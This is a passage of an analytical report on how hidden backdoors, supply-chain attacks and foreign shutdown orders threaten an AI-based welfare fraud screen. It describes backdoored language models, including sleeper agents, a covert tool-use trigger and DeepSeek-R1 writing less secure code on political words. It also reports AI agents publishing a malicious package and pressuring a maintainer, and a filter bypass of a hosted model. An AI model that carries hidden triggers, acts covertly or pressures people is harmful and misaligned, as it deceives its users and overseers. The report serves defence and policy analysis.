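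The same paper describes a Microsoft scanner that does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. For backdoors with a fixed output, it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the reasoning behind the 3/q rule, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters. On a harder task, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner worked out a usable trigger for most, but not all, of the six models.

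Scanners may also help an investigator without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a rebuilt sleeper agent that repeats a hateful sentence when the prompt starts with a particular marker. The method's top-ranked phrases were about deployment and close in meaning to the marker, but none set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Unlike random claims, such leads would show an auditor where to look.

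Monitoring a model's internal activity can miss a hidden trigger if it tracks the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, an open model in which the developers had planted a harmless trigger, nine tokens of Latin that make it switch from English to French. It found that the early layers recognise the trigger and the middle layers carry the signal in a form unrelated to how the model normally represents language. Classifiers that identify the language from the model's internal activity still indicated English until late in the process.

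*SilentCall* studies an attack in which a trigger makes an agent secretly use one of its tools while giving the user the same reply as it would without the trigger. The trigger can be an ordinary detail in the agent's instructions, so removing odd phrases from claim forms would not help. In a welfare office, an officer might read a correct summary of a claim while the agent sends the file elsewhere or changes a field in another database. *SilentCall* therefore checks the tool calls themselves. An integrator can do this if it logs them, but officers usually see only the summary.

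Reading a model's internal activity requires a copy of its weights, so the integrator could scan a model it had downloaded, but only the company in B can scan the hosted one.

### DeepSeek and the word Tibet

A model may also respond to a trigger that nobody planted. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affected the code written by DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. CrowdStrike ran the model without the filters that the hosted version might have.

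For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike gave each model 50 programming tasks. It varied only the sentence that introduced the task, using 121 versions such as "for a financial institution" and "based in Tibet", none relevant to the task. It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and another AI model scored the security of the code.

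R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no politically sensitive terms, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. R1 gave 250 answers under each condition, so the difference is about 20 vulnerable programs. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

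With 121 versions, chance alone would make about six look significant at the usual 5% level, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. But chance is unlikely to explain all the effects, because they cluster around topics the Chinese authorities consider sensitive. The scoring model is another source of error. It agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 checked answers, and any names such as Tibet in the code might have influenced its scores too. CrowdStrike also sells protection against the kind of flaw it found. Other researchers could settle most of these doubts, because R1 is public and CrowdStrike lists the words it used.

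CrowdStrike says it cannot determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have led the model to associate certain groups with bad behaviour in general. It also says that when one of these words appears, R1's code is worse on average but not insecure every time. The study covers a model from January 2025, so the figures may not apply to DeepSeek's later models.

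The refusals are easier to interpret. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often wrote a complete plan for the task in its visible reasoning and then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike ran the raw model, so the behaviour must come from the weights, which agrees with what *R1dacted* found about political questions.

For a decision system, it hardly matters that this weakness arose by accident. If a ministry's programmers used R1 to build a portal for Uyghur refugees, the portal might have more security holes than one for other applicants. Anyone who had read the study could also guess which portals to attack first. A test with neutral prompts would not have revealed the problem, because the prompts would not have contained the words that lead R1 to write less secure code.

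### Two attacks on one AI library

LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program switch between models from many companies. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that it has more than 95 million downloads a month. Attackers compromised the library twice in 2026, and its maintainers published detailed accounts both times.

The first attack began at another organisation. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Aqua, the company behind the security scanner Trivy, took several days to replace its keys after an earlier intrusion, so the intruders could have used a key that still worked to steal the new ones. On 19 March they compromised Trivy. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release process, and its maintainers believe the attackers got in that way.

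On 24 March the attackers used a maintainer's account to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install Python libraries. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched each machine for cloud keys and database passwords and sent them to an address that imitated LiteLLM's own. The malicious code was not in the project's public source code, so reading that source would not have revealed it.

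Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the package crashed his machine. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* notes that the two versions had no matching release in the public repository. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, but according to the timeline in Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, PyPI blocked them about three hours after the first upload.

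The second attack, on 21 October, went through the project's official release system. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces it to a file containing a master key, which the company published by mistake in May. Staff removed the file but did not cancel the key, and in October an attacker used it to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. LiteLLM (2026) says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the release. Checking only for an official release, which was missing in March, would therefore not have revealed this attack.

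The October version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems may download the same package many times, so probably far fewer organisations downloaded it. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach. Integrators that stayed on an older version escaped both attacks, which is good evidence for pinning ordinary software.

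Estimates of the damage from the March attack vary. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected organisations for LiteLLM alone, but an AI system wrote that summary. The Australian Federal Police estimate that the whole campaign, which included the March attack, affected more than 1,000 organisations and involved the theft of more than 500,000 credentials.

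Neither attack is known to have altered a decision, because the attackers were after credentials. But such a library handles every question the office sends to a model and every answer that comes back. The attackers could have changed a fraud score before it reached the officer, and testing the model directly would not have revealed the change. An intruder with stolen keys could also change the office's instructions to the model or start a new round of fine-tuning in the office's name.

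Other attacks spread more widely. In September 2025, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 180 packages on npm, the main site for JavaScript code. It stole a developer's credentials and used them to infect that developer's other packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, a similar program in May 2026 published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and of the Python package that customers use to access the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects to Mistral without that package.

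### Maintainers, strangers and AI agents

An attacker who cannot steal a maintainer's account can try to become a maintainer. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than expected. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a free compression library that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had sent useful improvements for more than two years, while other accounts pressed the tired volunteer in charge to share control. Jia Tan then gained the right to publish releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name or which country they worked in.

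In 2026 AI agents did similar things while under test. One published a malicious package that anyone could install, and in another incident an agent pressed an open-source maintainer to accept bad code. These incidents are weak evidence of how often commercial agents would do the same, since companies may test agents with fewer safeguards. But they suggest that a patient campaign like the xz attacker's could come to take little effort. A program can write to hundreds of maintainers at a time instead of the few a person could try to win over, and each volunteer still has to read the messages alone.

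If an agent causes the harm by accident, investigators may find it easier to learn what happened. The company that ran the test can check its records and tell the victims, as OpenAI eventually did with the Medicare portal, while a criminal group has no reason to do so. But a volunteer in E has less influence over a foreign AI company than the Australian prime minister had.

### What borders do for the attacker

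Suppose someone in F hijacks the volunteer's account in E, publishes a malicious release on a site in B, and has the stolen files sent to a rented server in C. The attacker needs only a few hours, but the police in A may have to ask the authorities in three countries for records. Formal requests often take months, and a hosting company may delete its logs before then.

These obstacles did not prevent arrests over the campaign behind the first LiteLLM attack. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two men in Western Australia on 26 August, 155 days after the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared. Police allege that the men belonged to TeamPCP, the group that researchers blame for the campaign. The two face 14 charges between them, and no court has yet decided the charges.

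The case was probably easier than most. The suspects lived in a country whose police cooperate closely with the FBI, and private researchers traced one of them through leaked passwords and a ten-year-old gaming profile (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*). Even then, one of the suspects is accused of refusing to hand over the passwords to his devices (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The arrests also did not protect LiteLLM from the second attack two months later, whose perpetrator is still unidentified. The creators of the original Shai-Hulud program are unknown too, and Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido says they may never be found.

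Attackers can also make code behave differently depending on the country it runs in. Aikido's researchers found that TeamPCP had deployed a program that wiped machines if they were in Iran. Location is the trigger for this backdoor, so testers outside Iran would never set it off. A supplier could test such a component thoroughly in other countries, find nothing, and ship it to a country where it destroys data. Someone could also alter a fraud screen's decisions in only one country, and tests run elsewhere would not reveal the change to that country's office.

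### What anyone can inspect

The strongest counterargument is that open components are easier to check than closed ones. An outsider discovered the March attack on LiteLLM the day it happened, and another found the xz backdoor about five weeks after the first infected release. Neither needed permission from the maintainer or help from a foreign government. After the March attack, LiteLLM could compare each of its earlier releases with the public source code and publish the results, so users in any country could repeat the comparison.

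CrowdStrike also relied on openness, since it could read R1's reasoning and rule out outside filters only because it had the model's weights. If DeepSeek had offered R1 only as a hosted service, the researchers could still have measured the quality of the code R1 wrote, but they couldn't have determined whether the model or a filter was responsible.

Components that can be inspected may still go uninspected. Both outsiders noticed something wrong because the attackers' mistakes had crashed a machine in one case and slowed a login in the other. Without those mistakes, the malicious code might have gone unnoticed for much longer among the systems' millions of lines. Weights are even harder to inspect. A reader can compare two versions of a program line by line and understand what changed, but the difference between two sets of weights is a long list of numbers.

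The welfare office therefore benefits from openness in only some parts of its system. Anyone can check the volunteer's library in E, and researchers can scan a downloaded model with the imperfect tools described above. Neither check is possible on the hosted model in B, and only the firm and the integrator see the labels from D. An attacker might well prefer bribing a labeller in D to taking over the library in E, because far fewer people see the labeller's work.

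## Switching a system off from abroad

Someone who bribes a labeller in D wants the fraud screen to keep running but get a few claims wrong. Switching the screen off is much cruder and requires no knowledge of how the system decides. The welfare office would notice within minutes, but that doesn't help much if whoever controls the switch is in another country.

### Ways to switch a system off

| Means | What the office loses | What it still has |
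|---|---|---|
| The company in B withdraws access to the hosted model | New scores, at once | Claim files and past scores |
| The cloud company in C closes the account | The screening software and every file in the account | Copies it keeps elsewhere, if any |
| A supplier revokes a licence or key | Any program that checks its licence, from the next check | The installed program, which may refuse to start |
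| Someone sends a command to a connected device | A document scanner or an identity-card reader, for example | The hardware, until a technician resets it |
| A supplier sends out an update that installs itself | Every machine that installs it | Machines that were off or set to wait |

Closing the cloud account does the most damage, because the records disappear along with the software. Officers could no longer see which claims they had already screened, and a claimant who appealed could not get a copy of the file. Revoking a licence can take longer to stop the software, since some programs check with the supplier only once a month. It does not disable a program that never contacts the supplier.

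### Attackers, suppliers and governments

The same switch can go off for three reasons, and the reason determines who can turn the system back on.

An attacker may take over the supplier's controls. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders entered the management network of a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom blamed Russia. Ukraine was the likely target, but modems stopped across Europe, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines.

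A supplier may also choose to cut off service because it is retiring a product, has not been paid, suspects abuse or no longer wants to serve a market. An attacker could use a stolen key to send many forbidden requests from a customer's account, so that the supplier's abuse team suspends it.

Finally, the supplier's government may order it to stop providing the service. The supplier may then be unable to help even if it agrees with its customer on every point, and most contracts excuse a company that stops in order to obey the law. By contrast, after an attack both the supplier and its customers want the service back, and if the supplier itself decided to stop, a customer can negotiate, pay or sue.

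These causes can combine. A supplier may shut off more than an order requires because it fears the penalties or cannot shut off less. The best-documented case, from June 2026, involved both a government's order and a company's decision about how to obey it.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that were supposed to block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic turned both off everywhere three days later.

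Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and a report of this reached the government. The Decoder, citing Axios, says that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Decoder instead says that the 90-minute deadline came with the written order that evening.

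The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes it as requiring a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. It covered foreigners inside the United States because American export rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export, a "deemed export" in legal terms. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the order applied until further notice.

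According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. By 10 p.m. both models were off for every customer, Americans included. Anthropic explained that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A customer's internet address shows roughly where a computer is, but not the user's nationality. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because the export rules treat foreigners with permanent residence in the United States as Americans. Most business customers also reach a model through their own software, so Anthropic doesn't learn which employee asked the question.

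| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick sends the order, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 23 June | An American customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets some organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
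| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the partial easing of 26 June, when a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The version with fewer safeguards came back before the version with more. This order makes some sense because the government could check a short list of organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but not the general public.

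Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely. His letter, as quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- find and fix security risks in the models;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, for these models and future ones;
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

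The restored models differed slightly from the withdrawn ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. An integrator whose software ignored that notice would receive answers from two models under one name.

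### What the government feared and what Anthropic answered

The government did not publish its reasons, and the two news agencies that saw the letter described it differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing the relevant laws. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Both may be right, if the letter named the legal category of risk but offered no evidence for it. According to Fortune (2026), Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. No public evidence supports this. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied" (*They screwed us*, 2026).

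Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It had the same tasks run on other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the vulnerabilities in the report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too. If these results are right, the order did not keep the capability from Chinese intelligence, which could have used a Chinese model. Anthropic also argued that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry, since no company can make a model that resists every bypass.

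The company ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but it has some outside support. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, which they argued could help adversaries more than it hindered them (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the response wildly disproportionate. The New York Times later reported that some of the officials involved had come to regard the report as misleading.

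In the officials' defence, they had to decide before anyone had done these comparisons. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. Someone who learns that one filter has failed can reasonably ask what else will get through. Anthropic's tests show that this bypass unlocked nothing special, but they cannot rule out that a slightly different one would have.

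Some people suspected the government of holding a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist. A judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind the blacklisting "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated, and no public evidence proves otherwise.

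The American government can make its own suppliers stop serving foreigners, but during its blacklisting dispute with Anthropic it worried about depending on one of those suppliers itself. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that the government's lawyer warned of "future sabotage", including changes to software the government had bought. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the company could not turn off or alter a model the Pentagon was using.

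### Doubts about the legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. Lawfare explains that such a letter lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Using one to restrict access to a hosted model was new, and lawyers raised several objections.

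The most basic objection is that nothing was exported in the usual sense. A customer of a hosted model sends and receives text, while the model stays on the supplier's computers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the US Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the supplier hands over no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the department's website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

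The export rules also define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name any such item. The government might have argued that it was controlling the models' answers, which users do receive, but the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not refer to individual outputs. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered every foreigner in the world.

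Lawfare nevertheless found the legal basis at least plausible on its face, unlike the basis for the earlier blacklisting. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual grounds for concern.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the government had exceeded the export-control statute. Customers have few other arguments, because that statute exempts such decisions from the general law under which people challenge federal agencies. Legion sued eleven days after the order, and the controls were gone a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful. A welfare office in A would have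 faced the same obstacles in a foreign court, and would also have had to show that it had a right to be heard there.

### The European reaction

French politicians from the far right to the radical left reacted in the same way. *The Anthropic episode*, by the Grenoble law professor Christakis, collects their comments on being unplugged overnight or living in a digital colony. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called the suspension the arrival of the "kill switch", which it defines as the immediate remote suspension of all or part of a digital service. The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. The Oxford professor Sandra Wachter told Fortune (2026) that everyone had known about the dependence on American technology, but nobody had really felt what it was like to face the switch.

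Christakis thinks the politicians misread the case. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and Americans lost access too. He concludes that the order singled out foreigners because export control, which distinguishes people by nationality, was the only law the government could use immediately. The Council, by contrast, wrote that the measure deliberately targeted non-Americans. Christakis's account is more convincing for the first two weeks, but it became weaker on 26 June. The department then favoured Americans, intentionally or not, by letting a group of American organisations back in while defenders of European hospitals and banks still had to wait.

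Accounts of the damage may also overstate it. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) says that many European institutions had built the models into their research, but the models had been available for only three days. A welfare office is unlikely to have added a model to its fraud screening that quickly, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. The same order would have been far more disruptive if it had applied to a model that thousands of organisations had used for a year.

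European researchers disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could match Mythos or Fable. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible threats of trade measures. The threats matter more than the contracts, because a contract with Anthropic could not have overridden Lutnick's order.

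### Cases outside frontier AI

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied stopping or suspending its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court about disconnecting the sanctioned official. The French Council adds that Nicolas Guillou, a judge at the same court, has lost access to American digital services since being sanctioned in 2025.

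In July 2025 the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost its Microsoft email and meetings service days after the European Union sanctioned it. Microsoft, an American company, had apparently applied the EU sanctions to a customer in India. Nayara sued in Delhi, saying that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the cut-off. Microsoft restored the service within days and said it was discussing continuity with the EU.

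In November 2024, some owners of solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere found them locked. The inverters, which convert a panel's output into usable current, were made by the Chinese company Deye, then in a commercial dispute with its American partner, Sol-Ark. Deye said an automatic check had locked units sold outside their authorised region, and denied that anyone had sent a command. Reuters could not establish how many units stopped. Even an automatic check would mean that the manufacturer could disable equipment in another country.

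Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain in 2025 to isolate them from outside signals. It found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network to update software, and could in theory stop the bus. The other bus, an older Dutch model, had no such connection. Yutong said it uses the link only for maintenance and follows local law. Ruter did not report that anyone had ever stopped a bus, and the test is not evidence that Yutong intends to.

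The ICC and Nayara cases began with sanctions, and the supplier's lawyers had to interpret how far those sanctions reached. The inverters and buses could be switched off without any legal interpretation, through a connection that the manufacturer had installed for ordinary maintenance.

### A second supplier under the same government

Buying from two suppliers protects against independent failures, which rarely happen at the same time, but it may not protect against a legal order, because one government can order both to stop on the same day.

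Suppose each of two American suppliers has about a 1% chance per year of a long stoppage. Half of that risk comes from its own troubles and half from an order that would cover every American supplier. The chance that an office loses both in the same year is

0.5% + 99.5% × 0.5% × 0.5% ≈ 0.5%.

The second supplier halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold. If the second supplier came under a different government and the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both would again be about 0.01%.

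Events in June 2026 were a partial test of whether customers could switch to another supplier. In the same weeks that customers lost Fable 5, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI complied without being ordered to, so a customer who lost Fable 5 could not move to the newest OpenAI model. But OpenAI had only delayed a launch, so its older models remained available as substitutes.

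How well a second supplier protects an office depends on what the order names.

| The order covers | Another American supplier | A supplier elsewhere | A copy on the office's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Works | Works | Works |
| One company | Works | Works, unless it resells that company's models | Works, without updates |
| All hosted models above some level of ability | Fails at that level | Works, unless it runs on American infrastructure | Works |
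| All American services to country A | Fails | Works, unless it runs on American infrastructure | Works while the hardware lasts |

The Anthropic order named two models of one company, so a second American supplier would have been enough as a backup. Infrastructure also matters because many specialist firms outside the United States rent their machines from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The French Council warns that hosting American services in France would not prevent a cut-off, because the company running them must still obey the US government.

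### What a fallback needs

An office that wants to keep screening while any of these orders is in force needs a model it can run itself. This requires a copy of the weights, hardware, people who can operate the model, and practice in switching to it.

The weights are the cheapest part of a spare system, because several capable models are free to download, and a supplier cannot take back a file that the office already holds. But the company in B usually keeps the model that the integrator adapted for the office, so the integrator would have to adapt the spare separately, using the same past claims. If a labeller in D had tampered with those claims, the spare would learn the same bias.

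The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes about 60 gigabytes and fits on one large graphics card. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it takes 671 gigabytes and needs a server with several such cards.

Suppose the office receives 500 claims a day, and the model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500 for each. At 1,000 tokens a second for reading and 30 for writing, one machine would process a day's claims in about three hours. The office could run them overnight and keep a second machine as a spare.

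An office that runs its own system would spend more on staff than on machines. Two machines at €25,000 each, replaced every four years, cost €12,500 a year. Two specialists, so that one can cover the other's holidays, might cost €160,000 a year. Ten offices could share the machines and specialists for about €17,000 a year each, but then a failure in the shared machine room would stop all ten.

An office is most likely to be caught unprepared when its software switches to another model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to look for every tool that called the suspended models, including indirect calls through other vendors, and to check which model their software would fall back on. An integrator may have set its product to use another model automatically if the usual one is unavailable. The office would then see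 no interruption, even though a model that nobody had tested on benefit claims was scoring them.

The office can prevent this by running settled claims through the spare model every few months and setting a separate threshold for it, since two models rarely give the same claim the same probability of fraud. It should also work from the spare for a full day at least once, with the connection to B turned off. Otherwise it may learn only during a real cut-off that the spare needs a login from the company it can no longer reach.

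A cheaper fallback is a rule for what officers do when they have no scores. Anthropic's models were unavailable for twelve working days, in which the office would have received 6,000 claims. If 4% were fraudulent and the screen normally caught 80% of those, the office would have missed 192 fraudulent claims. At €500 a month per claim, paying everyone on time and screening later would risk about €96,000, some of it recoverable. Holding every claim until the model returned would delay payment to 5,760 honest claimants. Paying first is clearly the better rule for most welfare offices, but they have to choose it before an outage.

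### When stopping a system is the safe thing to do

An office that no one could cut off would also be a danger. If the company in B discovered a backdoor in its model, everyone would want the company to stop the model in all countries at once. PyPI did something similar in March when it blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM without asking users' permission.

The EU AI Act requires this kind of control. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act. Christakis finds some irony in the European anger, because the American government had done in substance what Europe's own approach to AI safety requires. He thinks a European regulator with a credible warning of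 the same kind would also have come under pressure to act. He adds that this does not excuse the secrecy, the reported 90-minute deadline or the failure to warn allies.

Article 14 requires a safe state, but which state is safe depends on what the system decides. A bus can stop safely at the kerb but not in a tunnel. Stopping a fraud screen is safe if payments continue, but harmful if they stop too.

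Attackers can also use a stop control. Anyone who steals the credentials that let the company in B disable its model for everyone can disable it too. Viasat's modems stopped working because intruders had reached a management system built for legitimate use. An attacker might not need the credentials. Commerce acted in June within about a day of receiving reports from private companies, so a false but convincing report might have had the same effect. Nobody has suggested that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a hostile state could learn from the example.

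### Who should hold the switch

The decision to stop a system before anyone is sure of the danger can be written as a comparison. Let q be the chance that the danger is real, H the daily harm if it is real and the system stays on, and S the daily harm that switching off causes. Stopping during the investigation is better when q × H is greater than S, that is, when

q > S / H.

If switching the system off costs €1 million a day and the danger could cost €20 million a day, switching it off is justified when the probability of the danger is above 5%. The length of the investigation does not affect this choice, but a mistake costs more with each day the investigation lasts.

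Borders distort this calculation. If four-fifths of the users are abroad and the government that controls the switch counts only its own people's losses, S falls to €0.2 million and it will switch the system off at a probability of 1%. The distortion disappears if the danger would also fall mostly abroad, but a government worried about attacks on its own infrastructure will count all of the danger and only part of the disruption. A tested fallback in A makes S smaller for everybody, so a foreign government can stop a dangerous model without stopping welfare payments.

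This suggests dividing the power to switch a system off. The deployer should always be able to stop its own use, as Article 14 requires. The supplier should be able to stop a component for security reasons, since it may be the only party that sees an attack across many customers. A government should be able to order a stop, but only under a law that sets out when and how. Anthropic itself says that governments should have this power, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

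The notice could depend on the reason.

| Reason for stopping | Reasonable notice | What the customer should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is using the system for an attack now | None | An explanation within a day |
| A weakness, with no known harm | A few days | A restricted version or an older model in the meantime |
| Sanctions or export rules | Several weeks for public services | A chance to apply for an exemption |
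| The supplier's own business reasons | Months | Its data, and help with moving |

Deciding which row a case belongs to is the difficult part. The government treated June's bypass as an emergency, while Anthropic treated it as a minor weakness. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own tests, the June bypass would score low on added ability. An agreed scale would shorten such disputes, but a supplier should not score its own product. CAISI, which tested the old and new filters for the government, could do the scoring for American models.

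Giving notice also carries a risk, because anyone who wants to exploit a weakness learns how long they have. EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority orders its product off the market, but makes an exception for urgent risks. The exception is reasonable, but an authority in a hurry will always think its case urgent, so urgent orders should at least expire. If Lutnick's letter had been set to lapse after ten days unless he renewed it with written reasons, the department would have had to explain itself by 22 June to keep it in force.

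An appeal helps only if it is faster than the stoppage. A judge who could see the secret evidence within two or three days would have helped Legion more than a full trial a year later. Customers abroad also need a way to apply, because they may have the most to lose. The United States could let a foreign welfare office or hospital request the kind of exemption it gave its own organisations on 26 June.

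Country A cannot create any of these rights in B's law. It can negotiate for them, and it has something to offer if its own companies supply goods or services that B needs. Fortune (2026) noted that even after the controls ended, a risk remained that the government would turn off Anthropic's models whenever it saw fit. That risk also affects the company's value to investors, so B's own suppliers have a reason to want shutoffs to be slower and more predictable.

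## What the proposed protections can and cannot do

Country A could spend years negotiating with B over shutdowns, and the welfare office has to protect itself in the meantime. Governments, industry groups and companies have proposed many other protections, but most deal with one kind of interference and do little about the others. As of December 2026, many are still voluntary or have not taken effect.

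### Inventories of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with their versions, makers and dependencies. An integrator that keeps one can search it for LiteLLM after an attack and know within minutes whether its product contains a malicious version.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven large economies, published guidance on inventories for AI on 12 May. It recommends seven groups of entries: the inventory itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The dataset entries cover where the data came from and how people labelled it. The model entries cover the older model that a model was fine-tuned from, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the model's file that changes if anyone alters it.

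An accurate inventory of this kind would extend the welfare office's accountability horizon, because the office could see both the firm in D and the volunteer in E listed. It would also reveal shared dependencies, such as two of the integrator's suppliers running on the same company's cloud.

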